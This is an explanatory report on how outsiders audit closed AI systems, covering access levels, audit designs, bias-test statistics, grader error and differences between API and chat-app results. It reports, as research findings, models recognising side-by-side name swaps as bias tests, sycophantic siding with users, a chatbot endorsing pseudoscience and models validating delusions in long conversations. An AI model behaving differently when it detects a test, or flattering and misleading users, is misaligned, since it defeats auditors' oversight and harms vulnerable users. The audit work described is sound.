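# Auditing Closed AI Systems from Outside: APIs, Scraping and Crowdsourcing, and How They Fail

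## What an external auditor can and cannot see

An AI audit is an empirical study that compares how a system behaves with how it ought to behave. Academics, journalists and campaign groups have audited search engines, advertising systems, face recognition and chatbots, usually without help from the vendor, the company that makes or runs the system and controls access to it. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 of these studies and defines an audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) adds that an audit is part of a wider effort to hold somebody accountable.

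The word "audit" also has a meaning closer to accountancy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims, which gives others assurance that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, uses the term for anything from checking paperwork to testing outputs to inspecting a system's inner workings. A vendor could pass an inspection of its paperwork and still sell a product that treats its customers unequally, so the word "audited" means little unless the reader knows what the auditor examined.

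Suppose a tenants' association suspects that a popular chatbot gives worse advice about eviction notices to people who write in halting English than to fluent writers. Three kinds of auditor could investigate. Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but they work for the vendor whose product they are judging. Hired auditors work under contract, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that they may cater to the client. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports gives an example in a 2022 paper on public-interest audits. Critics had accused HireVue, which makes job-interview software, of bias. HireVue hired an auditing firm, which examined one narrow hiring test rather than the company's evaluation of candidates as a whole, and HireVue then announced a success.

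The tenants' association would be an external auditor, someone who tests a system without working for the vendor or being hired by it. It chooses its own question and publishes what it likes, but has less access to the system than an auditor the vendor employs or hires.

### Degrees of access

The minimum an auditor can have is black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. The association has this as soon as one of its members opens the chat interface, the website or app where ordinary users talk to the chatbot. It may also pay to use the vendor's API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to the system.

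White-box access is the opposite extreme. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* as full access to the system. This includes the weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds), the activations (the values those weights produce while the model processes a text) and the gradients (measures of how small changes inside the model would alter its output). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

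Partial or "grey-box" access lies between the two, but the term has more than one meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to what surrounds the model but not the model itself: logs, records of the tools it used, and the system prompt, the instructions that the vendor or another business places before the user's message. A company that runs somebody else's model typically has this second kind of access. An auditor may have one kind and none of the other.

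Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which includes information about how people built and deployed the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and the vendor's own test results, as well as technical help from its engineers. Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff. An auditor can have the model's weights and still lack much of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access usually leaves out the training data.

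The tenants' association would get different evidence from each degree of access. With black-box access, it can ask the same question in two kinds of English and compare the answers. With logs and the system prompt, it could look for an instruction to simplify answers for certain users and check whether real tenants had received less detailed advice. Vendor documents might show that the company had tested for this problem and found it.

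White-box access also lets researchers test whether a model represents a difference between users. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might answer conservative and liberal users differently. Researchers can train a classifier, a simple program that sorts cases into groups, to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no representation of the difference to act on, which is better evidence of equal treatment than any number of matching answers.

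Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but no finite number of good answers proves that a fault is absent unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the system. An outsider also cannot tell which part of the product causes a fault. If prompts in halting English get worse advice, the cause might be the weights, the system prompt or a filter between the model and the user. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends it as the necessary minimum. Most outsiders cannot get more access than this, and Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still rest on public information and public products.

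### Why vendors refuse more

Vendors have several reasons for keeping outsiders at this distance, and most of them deserve a hearing.

Trade secrecy is the most familiar reason for limiting auditors' access. Many companies treat their code as a competitive advantage and worry, according to Consumer Reports, that whatever they share with one partner will end up with a rival. Even small disclosures can matter. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that outsiders can infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. They add that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Casper and colleagues argue, however, that finance and nuclear inspection have long managed such risks with confidentiality rules and on-site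 work, and that AI companies may lose more secrets through their own staff, because they constantly recruit from each other.

Secrecy can also protect users. Google guards its ranking code and keeps adjusting it because website owners would otherwise push poor pages to the top of the results.

Privacy is a stronger objection to outside access than critics of the industry tend to admit. Facebook cited privacy when it cut off Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data on people who took an online quiz and, through a loophole in Facebook's APIs, on their friends. In the eviction case, auditors might settle the question faster with the chatbot's real conversation logs than with any experiment, but those logs would also contain tenants' names, debts and family troubles.

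Security is another reason to limit auditors' access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator might use a version without refusals to prepare a cyberattack, and that a leaked account of how the safeguards fail would help other attackers. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits than vendors now permit, accept that some details should stay confidential. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats for this reason.

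Protecting its reputation is a vendor's least sympathetic reason for restricting access. Deeper access might expose poor performance or careless management, and lead to lawsuits. A vendor may also reasonably fear that an auditor who lacks context will misread a result and judge it unfairly. But that fear is an argument for more access, since Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with more time and information to overstate dangers less often. They also concede that supervising outsiders takes staff time, which a company may not have to spare.

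These are strong reasons not to hand over weights or logs without safeguards, but much weaker reasons not to let people query a product that is already on sale. Vendors still restrict automated testing of such products, and researchers who ignore the restrictions take a legal risk.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The social sciences already had a method for people who can see only inputs and outputs. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In the matched-pair version, two testers alike in every relevant way except race ask about the same flat. A landlord may turn away any one applicant for many reasons, but a consistent gap in treatment across many pairs points to race.

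Later researchers wrote equivalent résumés instead of sending people, put "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and counted the replies. This gives better control, since two human testers always differ in more ways than one, but a name can hint at social class as well as race. The tenants' association has the same problem, because halting English may be harder to understand as well as hinting at who is writing. Its two versions of the question must state every fact of the case equally clearly.

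Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) applied the method to internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*. They noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually concerns a single named company, which will probably resist. The work resembles investigative reporting more than a survey. They proposed five designs: code audits, "noninvasive" studies of what users report or share, scraping audits, sock puppet audits and crowdsourced audits. Bandy's revision dropped the user studies and added the carrier puppet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) lists the API audit as a separate method, while Bandy counts it as a kind of scraping audit.

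In a code audit, researchers read the program's code. One team in Bandy's review did this with New York City's forensic DNA software and found that a supposedly minor change had made it discard data and judge less accurately who had contributed to a sample. Outsiders rarely get the code unless a vendor publishes it or the law requires disclosure, as in 1984, when American regulators ordered disclosure of the ranking rules in SABRE, a flight-booking system whose owner, American Airlines, had favoured its own flights. Even with the code, auditors may not be able to tell how a system behaves. Sandvig and colleagues remark that nobody should expect to find a line that checks a person's race and then discriminates, and expert programmers have publicly disagreed about what the published ranking code of the discussion site Reddit does.

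The other audit designs test a system's behaviour without examining its code. Scraping means using a program to collect what a website or app displays. Latanya Sweeney used this method for 2,184 searches of people's names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest tended to appear beside names associated with Black people.

A sock puppet is an account that researchers create to imitate a user and record what the system shows it. In a 2020 study, puppets posing as white users received more housing advertisements, while those posing as African Americans received more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes. A carrier puppet also imitates a user, but its actions affect what real users see. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker posed as ordinary advertisers on Facebook and placed advertisements for careers in science and technology with gender-neutral settings. The system showed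 them to fewer women than men.

Crowdsourced audits recruit real users as testers. One such study compared Google results for 350 Dutch-speaking users across 27 social and political searches and found no substantial differences due to personalisation. Consumer Reports extends the term to people who share records of their ordinary use. This practice, now often called data donation, is close to the user study, a method Bandy left out.

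The standard example of an API audit is *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini's 2018 test of commercial face-analysis services. One of them, Face++, had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

Applied to the eviction advice, the methods would produce quite different evidence.

| Method | What the tenants' association would do | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
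| Code audit | Read the vendor's software and system prompt, if it could get them | Whether an explicit rule treats users differently; little about habits the model learned in training |
| API audit | Send thousands of paired questions, score the answers, average the difference within pairs | Whether the style of English changes the advice from the model behind the API |
| Scraping | Collect conversations that users have made public | Examples of real advice, from people who chose to publish it |
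| Sock puppets | Build up accounts with fluent or halting histories, then ask one identical question from each | Whether the app treats a user differently because of past conversations |
| Carrier puppet | If the app carried advertisements, place one for a legal-aid clinic | Which real users the system steers towards help |
| Crowdsourcing | Ask fluent speakers and learners to put a set question from their own accounts | What people with real accounts receive, with many differences between them besides language |
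| Data donation | Ask tenants for records of past conversations | What advice tenants received when they needed it; not, by itself, why |

### The match between test and real use

These methods differ most in ecological validity. A test has high ecological validity if its people, questions and conditions resemble those of real use closely enough for the result to carry over. Sandvig and colleagues describe a trade-off in field experiments. Realistic settings help the findings generalise, but the researcher gives up some control, which makes causes harder to establish.

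The API audit gives the association the most control, because it can send pairs of questions that differ only in how fluent the English is. But a frightened tenant may paste in half of the landlord's letter, leave out the date and come back with six more questions, on an account that already holds months of conversations. A test made of single, polished questions would not show whether the gap in the answers fluent and halting users get grows over such an exchange or disappears once the chatbot asks what the letter said.

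Donated conversations come from real use, but the people who donate them may differ in more than their English. Learners of English may have had harder cases, or asked later, when less could be done, and either would make the advice they received look worse. Sandvig and colleagues raise this objection to every design in which the researcher only observes. They also warn about who takes part. If few learners of English volunteer, the study may not detect the problem.

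An auditor can combine methods to get some of the benefits of each. The association could take its questions from donated conversations, rewrite each in two kinds of English, run the pairs through the API, and then have volunteers repeat a sample in the app. An early study of Google search, from 2013, also combined methods, using both recruited users and sock puppets, and found that personalisation altered 11.7% of results on average.

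## Testing a model by sending it queries through its API

In an API audit, a program replaces the paired testers who asked landlords about the same flat. It sends a model many requests that differ in one detail, and the auditor measures how much the answers differ. Hiring is a simpler example than eviction advice because a screening tool can return yes or no, so nobody has to judge the quality of written advice.

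### Building the test

An auditor first needs a claim that the data could contradict. "The model is racist" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test the claim that a named model, when screening applicants for entry-level jobs, recommends a phone interview equally often for people with distinctively Black and distinctively White names. The auditor should write down the claim, the outcome and the smallest gap that would matter before collecting any data, because anyone who compares enough groups, jobs and models will find a gap by chance. With 36 independent comparisons and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84% even if the model treats everybody alike.

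The auditor then sends matched prompts, submitting each résumé twice and changing only the name. The audit needs many names, because any single name carries associations besides race, and each group of names must appear equally often with each résumé. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report failing to balance the names in one part of their study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, but the schedule had accidentally given the Black names weaker applications. When they distributed the applications evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

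The two versions should also go in separate requests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications side by side, identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but they never did so for applications shown singly. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of how they treat race in particular.

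The auditor then holds everything else fixed, including the model's identifier, the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word. Sending both queries in a pair close together and in random order helps because the vendor may change the model without announcing it, and the change should affect both queries equally.

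Identical requests can return different answers even at temperature 0, so auditors repeat them. Repeats have limited value, though, as the variance of the estimated gap shows:

variance = B/m + W/(m × k)

Here m is the number of résumés, k is the number of times the auditor repeats each pair, B measures how much the true gap varies from one résumé to another, and W measures the chance variation between repeats. Raising k shrinks only the second term, so ten thousand queries about one résumé give a very precise estimate of the gap for that résumé only.

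Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but refusals need their own category. If the model refuses more often for one group and the auditor discards refusals, the data will miss part of the unequal treatment.

### A name-swap test in numbers

Suppose an auditor sends 500 résumés twice each, once with a White name and once with a Black name, and gets these results:

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
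|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | 270 pairs | 20 pairs |
| White name: no | 10 pairs | 200 pairs |

The model recommends an interview for 290 of the 500 White-named applicants (58%) and 280 of the Black-named ones (56%). The gap comes entirely from the 30 pairs in which the answers differ. If b is the number of pairs where only the White name got a yes, c the number where only the Black name did, and n the number of pairs, then:

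gap = (b − c)/n = (20 − 10)/500 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √29.8 / 500 = 1.09 percentage points

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the auditor repeated the study with new résumés. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.1 to 4.1 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, and with a gap twice as large as the auditor observed.

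To plan a bigger study, let d be the share of pairs whose answers differ and g the gap the auditor wants to detect:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size g at the 5% threshold. With d at 6% and g at 2 points, the auditor needs about 1,170 pairs, or 2,340 queries. Using unrelated résumés for the two groups would take roughly 19,300 queries, because differences between the résumés would add noise that matching removes. If the model is less consistent and 15% of pairs differ, the auditor needs about 2,900 pairs. Detecting a gap of 1 point instead of 2, with d back at 6%, takes about 4,700 pairs.

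### When no failure turns up

Some audits look for a rare failure instead of a gap. For example, the tenants' association might send the chatbot 300 questions to check whether it ever tells people to ignore a court date, and find no such answer.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

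If the model gives the dangerous answer once in every 1,000 queries on average, an audit of 300 queries has a 74% chance of missing it. If a million tenants a year asked such questions, about 1,000 of them would get that answer. The association would need 3,000 queries without a dangerous answer to bring its upper bound on the rate down to 1 in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the queries are independent and resemble the questions whose failure rate the association wants to know. Three hundred rewordings of one question about one court date meet neither condition, so the bound on the failure rate would be far too low.

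### Gender Shades and the follow-up

Auditors tested commercial face analysis this way before they tested chatbots, but they could not match their inputs as closely, because nobody can photograph the same person with a different skin type. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) instead used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker. In April and May 2017, they tested the APIs of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which labelled each face male or female.

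Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which hid how unevenly the errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but at least 61% of each vendor's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain this by examining the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included many people of both lighter and darker skin. On these portraits, Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

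The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. All three companies released new versions, IBM first. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Vendor | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 |
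|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Naming the companies probably helped make them improve, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much those two companies improved without being named. The vendors might also have tuned their systems to this kind of photograph, though the researchers had not given them the portraits.

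IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was more than 99% confident. Microsoft and Face++ had returned no confidence scores in the 2017 audit, so an outsider could not have made the same calculation for them.

Kairos engaged publicly with the findings, while Amazon, responding to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that a technology should not be outlawed just because some people might abuse it. In June 2020, after widespread protests over racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended police use of their products. By then, the audit was one of several sources of pressure.

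### Name swaps on language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the name-swap test on fourteen language models. They took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, with the temperature set to 0.

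GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. With these counts, the formulas above give a gap of 2.12 points and an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Gao and colleagues got the same interval by repeatedly resampling whole postings, which is more careful because the four pairs that share a posting are not independent.

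None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overshot neutrality and then moved back towards it. This is plausible, but the study tested only one older model, and every result depends on one prompt.

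Vohra and Ravikiran found even less. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. When models rated job applications one at a time, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, too small a difference to remain significant. To learn what their test could detect, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The test measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Null results are much more informative when reported with this kind of check. The audit also used only 12 basic applications in each field, far fewer than the postings in the larger study, so the two audits conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

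A model can show different biases when asked different questions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five models' average estimates were higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found no model from 2024 or later that significantly favoured men for interviews. A model that passes an audit of interview decisions could therefore still suggest lower salaries for women.

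Part of the gap Keita and colleagues found came from wording, because they used descriptions such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect in some tests, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Swapping only the names would have missed the rest, but changing the names, titles, pronouns and descriptions together doesn't by itself show which of them the model responded to.

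### Wording and realism

An audit's results can depend more on how a prompt signals the user's identity than on which identity it signals. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked for medical, salary and legal advice while indicating the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit label. They measured how each cue shifted the answer to each prompt. When the cue was the same, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. When the racial group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation fell to about 0.66. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, results with some cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers, while results with others suggested the opposite.

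This result matters to the tenants' association because "halting English" could mean missing articles, misspellings, short sentences or a translated phrase, and each might change the advice differently. Testing several versions costs little if the association spreads its existing budget over them. *BiAxisBias* (2026) describes this choice as one between 200 responses to one prompt template and 200 spread across many. Collecting more responses to a single template cannot show how unusual that template is.

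Audit prompts are also simpler than real ones. A prompt that asks for a one-word verdict on a short profile leaves out the company's hiring policy, its previous candidates and the recruiter's follow-up questions. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Even a realistic prompt may get a different answer through the API than in the vendor's app.

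### Errors by the grader

Free-text answers need a grader, and auditors with thousands of answers often use another language model. Suppose it catches a share s of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If those shares are the same for both groups, then:

measured gap = (s − f) × true gap

A grader that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones makes a 2-point gap in failure rates look like 1.6 points. Missed failures also weaken the evidence from a test with no flags. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, 300 answers without a flag give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.7%, not the 1% a perfect grader would give.

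Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a false gap. The chatbot might answer tenants with halting English in plainer words but give them equally sound advice. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of plain answers and 2% of elaborate ones, the association would report a 3-point gap in quality that did not exist, and a larger sample would make that result look more certain.

One check is to switch to another grader. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examines the effect of doing this in comparisons between AI systems. Another check is to reword the grader's instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) gives an automated grader each item under two wordings, and cautions that a changed verdict is an error only if both wordings ask the same thing. The association should also have housing advisers mark a random sample of answers, without telling them which kind of tenant asked.

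Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), the collection of applications that Vohra and Ravikiran used, experts agreed on 92% of lending cases and 88% of hiring cases, but only 67% of triage cases.

### Cost

The 2,340 queries in the worked example would cost $2.34 at a tenth of a cent each and $234 at ten cents. A small organisation could probably afford either. Costs rise when auditors test more models, cues and wordings. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests, and Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts. Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than query fees. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and found that they often had to adapt existing tools or build their own.

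Vendors sometimes help pay for an audit's queries. Vohra and Ravikiran disclosed that Google gave them credits to query its Gemini model. Such help allows larger samples, but it also gives the vendor some influence over which audits happen.

### Settings and outputs that vendors no longer expose

Gao and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, and for the GPT-5 models they switched off reasoning, the text that a model generates before its answer. An auditor could not use the same settings on some newer models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature. According to Anthropic, the model's developer, a request returns an error if it disables reasoning or supplies the opening words of the answer, a technique that can hold a model to a fixed format. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI also fixes the temperature of Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists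 five levels of reasoning effort, none of which is "off".

Some APIs return token probabilities, the model's odds for each possible next word. If the model answers without reasoning, a single query can then show that "yes" had a 60% chance. Without token probabilities, the auditor has to repeat the prompt about 2,300 times to estimate that chance to within 2 percentage points. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quoted an error message stating that token probabilities are "not supported with reasoning models", though they still worked for GPT-5.1. EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, lists token probabilities and temperature among the settings that GPT-6 Astra rejects. OpenAI's general API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

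Some of these restrictions have reasonable explanations. Token probabilities can expose a vendor's trade secrets, and they are less useful for a model that reasons, because its final answer depends on whatever reasoning it generated. Testing with reasoning switched on may also be closer to how customers use the model. In a small exploratory test, Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, and the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009.

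The restrictions still make comparisons harder. Vohra and Ravikiran could not disable reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated an average of 327 reasoning tokens per request while the other models generated none in the main tests, so a difference between Gemini and the others might come from the setting rather than the model. An auditor may also be unable to read the reasoning to check whether it mentioned an applicant's name. Anthropic omits Claude Fable 5's reasoning text by default and offers a summary on request, but the summary can leave out such a mention.

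## Why API results may not describe the product people use

Most tenants who ask a chatbot about an eviction notice type the question into the vendor's app. The app may add material to the question before the model receives it, and may alter the answer before the tenant reads it. An API request skips or changes some of these steps, so the same question can get different advice.

### What the app adds to the model

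| Layer | In the chat app | In a basic API request |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The vendor chooses which model answers, sometimes message by message, and may try out new versions on some accounts | The customer names a model, though the vendor may still decide which version runs |
| System prompt | The vendor adds hidden instructions on matters such as tone and safety | The customer writes the instructions or leaves them out |
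| Memory | The vendor may add saved facts about the user and parts of earlier conversations | The model receives only what the request contains |
| Search and other tools | The model may search the web or use other tools without the user asking | The model has no tools unless the customer switches them on |
| Filters | The vendor may block or replace a message or an answer | The vendor may apply different filters |
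| Post-processing | The app formats the answer and may add citations | The customer receives the raw text |

Most of these differences exist because developers use the API to build their own products. A company that makes accounting software does not want ChatGPT's tone or its memories about users, so API customers supply their own instructions, history and tools.

Suppose a tenant writes "landlord say I go friday what I do". In the app, the vendor's router might send the message to a slower model because it looks urgent. The app might also add from memory that the tenant lives in Leeds and has two children, and find the current notice period through a web search. Through the API, the model would get only those eight words.

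Outsiders often cannot tell which layers are active. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI announced it might move sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, but they found no indication that the API does the same. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that audits usually test either a model alone or a finished application as a black box, and so miss how the parts in between affect one another.

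### The same benchmarks through both channels

The broadest comparison is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat interface. The questions came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the others covered social bias, factual recall and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily). Testing through an app is slow, so the researchers used a shortened version of the six general benchmarks, with 858 questions instead of 28,659.

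Between March and May 2026, their program submitted every question five times through each channel, opening a new conversation each time with memory and personalisation switched off. It held every request until all the sessions were ready, so that the app and the API received a question within seconds of each other. An unannounced update therefore could not explain the difference. The researchers also switched off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search.

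The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points, but the results for single benchmarks varied much more:

| System and benchmark | API score | App score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, avoiding sycophancy | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, working out what a sentence refers to | 94.0% | 75.0% |
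| Claude Opus 4.6, science questions | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, avoiding social bias | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The app was also less consistent than the API. Two attempts at the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app.

Someone choosing between systems would care more about their order than their exact scores, and the order often changed between API and app. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). It was 0.96 for factual recall, where the systems scored from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 for a test of academic knowledge where they all scored between about 92% and 96%. With scores that close, some systems would probably swap places even between two rounds of API testing.

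The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts that other people had published for five of the systems. The average gap between app and API scores, regardless of which was higher, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. A simple average of the separate benchmark results in the paper's appendix gives smaller gaps but also shows no improvement, with about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after. In one case, adding the prompt lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's API score on a sentence-completion test from 88% to 63%, much further from the app's 91%. The published prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still explain part of the gap. Changing the temperature and similar settings had no significant effect on accuracy in the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

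The study's main limitation is that Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API served the same snapshot, meaning one fixed version of the model's weights. They matched the two by name and by the vendors' documentation. If a vendor runs a different version in its app, some of the gap comes from the difference between models rather than from the layers around them. This distinction doesn't matter to a tenant who gets worse advice, but an auditor needs it to tell the vendor what to fix.

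### A gap with no fixed direction

If apps always differed from APIs by about the same amount, auditors could simply correct for it. Two other comparisons suggest that they cannot.

For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using material from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one test, each model judged 1,000 quarrels twice, once as told by each side, so a model that found the teller blameless both times was siding with whoever asked.

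ChatGPT sided with both tellers of a quarrel 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek did so less often in the app, in 43.0% of quarrels compared with 82.3% through the API. When the researchers combined this test with three other measures, such as whether a model softened deserved criticism, the app was more sycophantic than the API for every vendor except DeepSeek.

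Wang and colleagues had run a smaller version of the same two-sided test on GPT-5.3, the version of ChatGPT that Klem and Peters used, and found the app 3 points *less* sycophantic than the API. The studies used different accounts and different samples of quarrels, and OpenAI may have changed the product between them. Still, an auditor who used the gap from either study to correct an API result could easily make it less accurate.

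*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) tested several chatbots over four months, asking each to rate from 0 to 100 the scientific credibility of a statement that presented ethnic nationalism as evolutionary biology. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave average ratings of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. By February 2026, the API average was 75.0 but the web average was 5.5, because thirteen of the fifteen web answers contained only a zero. Gemini 3 Pro rated the statement higher on the web, at 35.7, than through the API, at 15.0.

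Anyone monitoring Grok only through its API would have missed an earlier and more worrying change, which made the public product endorse pseudoscience much more reliably. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. About two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version, while the API average stayed at 24.8.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires. It reports less hostility through the API than in the chat interface, although one might expect vendors to make the public product gentler.

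### Long conversations about delusions

Benchmarks mostly consist of single questions, but some of the most serious complaints about chatbots concern conversations that lasted for hours. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and channel (ChatGPT or the API). Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who opened with a conspiracy theory, signs of mania or a similar theme. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

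Two assistants graded every reply. They looked for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help, and gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The average totals per reply were:

| Model | Harmful, API | Harmful, app | Helpful, API | Helpful, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

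GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 looked somewhat better through the API. Testing only the API would therefore have exaggerated OpenAI's progress, because harmful behaviour fell more than sixfold between the two models in the API but only about threefold in the app. The results differed even though OpenAI offers the two API models in the study specifically for testing how ChatGPT behaves.

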